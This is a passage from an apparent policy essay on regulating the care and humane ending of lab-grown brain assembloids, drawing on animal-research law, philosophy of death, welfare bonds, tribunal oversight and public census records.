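Under the EU directive on animal research, which Britain adopted before leaving the EU, a vet or another competent person decides at the end of a procedure whether to keep the animal alive. If it is likely to stay in moderate or severe pain, the laboratory must kill it. The 1986 Act lists acceptable methods, such as an overdose of anaesthetic, and a licensed establishment doesn't need a project licence to kill a rat by one of them. Similarly, American reporting rules from USDA, the agriculture department, don't count proper euthanasia as painful. These laws require the death to be humane but mostly don't require anyone to justify it, though the CHIMP Act is an exception.

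Philosophers disagree about whether a painless death harms an animal. Epicurus argued that death can't harm anyone, because the dead aren't there to suffer it. Thomas Nagel replied in 1970 that death harms people by depriving them of the good things they would otherwise have had. On his view, whether killing an assembloid would harm or help it depends on whether its future would have been pleasant or miserable, which nobody can tell.

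Peter Singer thinks killing is worse when the victim has plans for the future, because death stops the victim from carrying them out. An assembloid almost certainly has no plans. But neither does a newborn baby, and most people think killing a baby is terrible, so plans can't be all that matters. Jeff McMahan argues that losing a good future matters less to a being that has few psychological links to it, such as memories and intentions. If the DishBrain cultures felt anything, losing their future would matter less to them on this view, since they seemed to relearn the game in every session. An assembloid that kept its learning for months would have a stronger claim to its future.

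The case against painlessly killing the invented assembloid is therefore weak, but it would get stronger if researchers found lasting memory or signs of pleasure. Switching off the pump would be the cheapest way to kill it and perhaps the worst, because neurons that run out of oxygen can release a wave of abnormal activity before they die. The carer should first add an anaesthetic to the fluid, check that the recordings have gone quiet, and then destroy the tissue quickly.

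The rule on killing also determines how large the bond must be. If the law allowed the company to kill the assembloid after 90 days' notice, the bond would have to cover about £2,500 of care during that period. If the law banned killing, as it nearly does for the chimpanzees, the bond would have to cover care for the tissue's whole life. The larger bond is the safer starting point, because Parliament can relax the rule later but can't collect money from a company that no longer exists. The company should get the balance back if it follows the approved plan, and lose it if the tissue dies of neglect.

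### Who decides, and how anyone would know

The company saves money if the assembloid dies, while the guardian may lose her fee. The tribunal that appointed the guardian should therefore make the final decision, after hearing from both of them and from a neuroscientist whom the company doesn't pay. It should first ask whether a competent operator will take the tissue, and should approve killing only if continued care, transfer and storage all look worse for the assembloid than death or cost far more than the possible benefit to it would justify.

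The company should give the regulator, the guardian and the owner 90 days' notice of any planned ending. It should also warn the regulator when it has less than six months' money left, or when carers it can't easily replace are about to leave. A senior NIH official learned only when she visited Alamogordo that most of the staff there planned to leave. If the company fails without warning, the trust should immediately pay a standby operator named in the licence, so that care continues while the tribunal decides.

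If an infection is destroying the tissue, or its activity suggests severe distress and nothing calms it, the carer and the outside neuroscientist could agree to kill the tissue at once. They would have to keep the recordings and report to the tribunal within a day.

To help people detect abandonment, the regulator's public list of sentience candidates should also show each system's operator, the balance of its bond, the date of its last independent check and, eventually, how its life ended. NIH's *Chimpanzee Management Program* describes a yearly public census of the agency's chimpanzees and the cost of their care. A census of hybrid systems should also account for every system. If an operator began the year with 20 systems, made five and received two, its report should cover 27. If it lists 22 alive, three dead and one transferred, one is missing, and an inspector should ask where it went.

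Even Harvard's famous organoids would benefit from such a record. Harvard FAS says the lab now has some that are seven years old, while Scientific American says the team kept some for two more years "before ending the experiment". The two accounts may describe different organoids, but a reader can't tell which are still alive.
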